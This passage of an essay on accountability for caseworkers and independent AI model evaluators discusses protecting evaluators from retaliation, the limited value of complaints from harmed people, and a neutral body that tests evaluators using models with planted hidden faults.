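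Anonymity is easier to give a caseworker than an evaluator. An office decides thousands of cases, so it can hide who made each decision. A laboratory may have one evaluator who writes two reports a year, and everyone will know who wrote them. The laboratory should still be free to publish a reply or ask another expert for a second opinion. It should not be able to cite that opinion as grounds for ending the evaluator's contract. Someone who took no part in the dispute should make that decision.

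### Complaints from affected people

When affected people have a right to complain, the tester doesn't alone decide which failures get attention. Applicants don't depend on the manager, and they know things about their lives that aren't in the file. An applicant who sees that the office counted her sister's wages as her own can point out an error that no tester thought to plant, and the tester can then add it to the next round of tests.

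Green is sceptical of relying on people who have been harmed to request a review. Doing so puts the work on those who may have the least time and money for it, and they may not know that an algorithm was involved. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, a caseworker who missed 20 wrongful refusals will face two appeals. Complaints are therefore a useful source of examples but a poor measure of the share of errors a caseworker catches.

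Complaints from people harmed are even less useful for checking the evaluator. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud is unlikely to know which model the criminal used, let alone that an evaluator missed a fault in it. There are exceptions, such as Hugging Face, which noticed the attack on its own systems. The laboratory's employees, other researchers and companies that use the model are in a better position to complain. The laboratory itself needs a way to report an evaluator's misconduct, but it could also wear her down with complaints, so a neutral body should be able to reject weak ones quickly without asking her to answer each in full.

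An office could check the caseworker's work with frequent planted files, a separate appeals team and an easy way for applicants to complain. A body that neither hires the evaluator nor sells services to laboratories needs to test her. This body could give several testing organisations the same model with a hidden fault, publish how each looked for it, and remove from the register only those that repeatedly fell below a standard it had set in advance. It should have no say in which laboratory an organisation examines next, because the evaluator would then have to please it as well as those who already appoint her.
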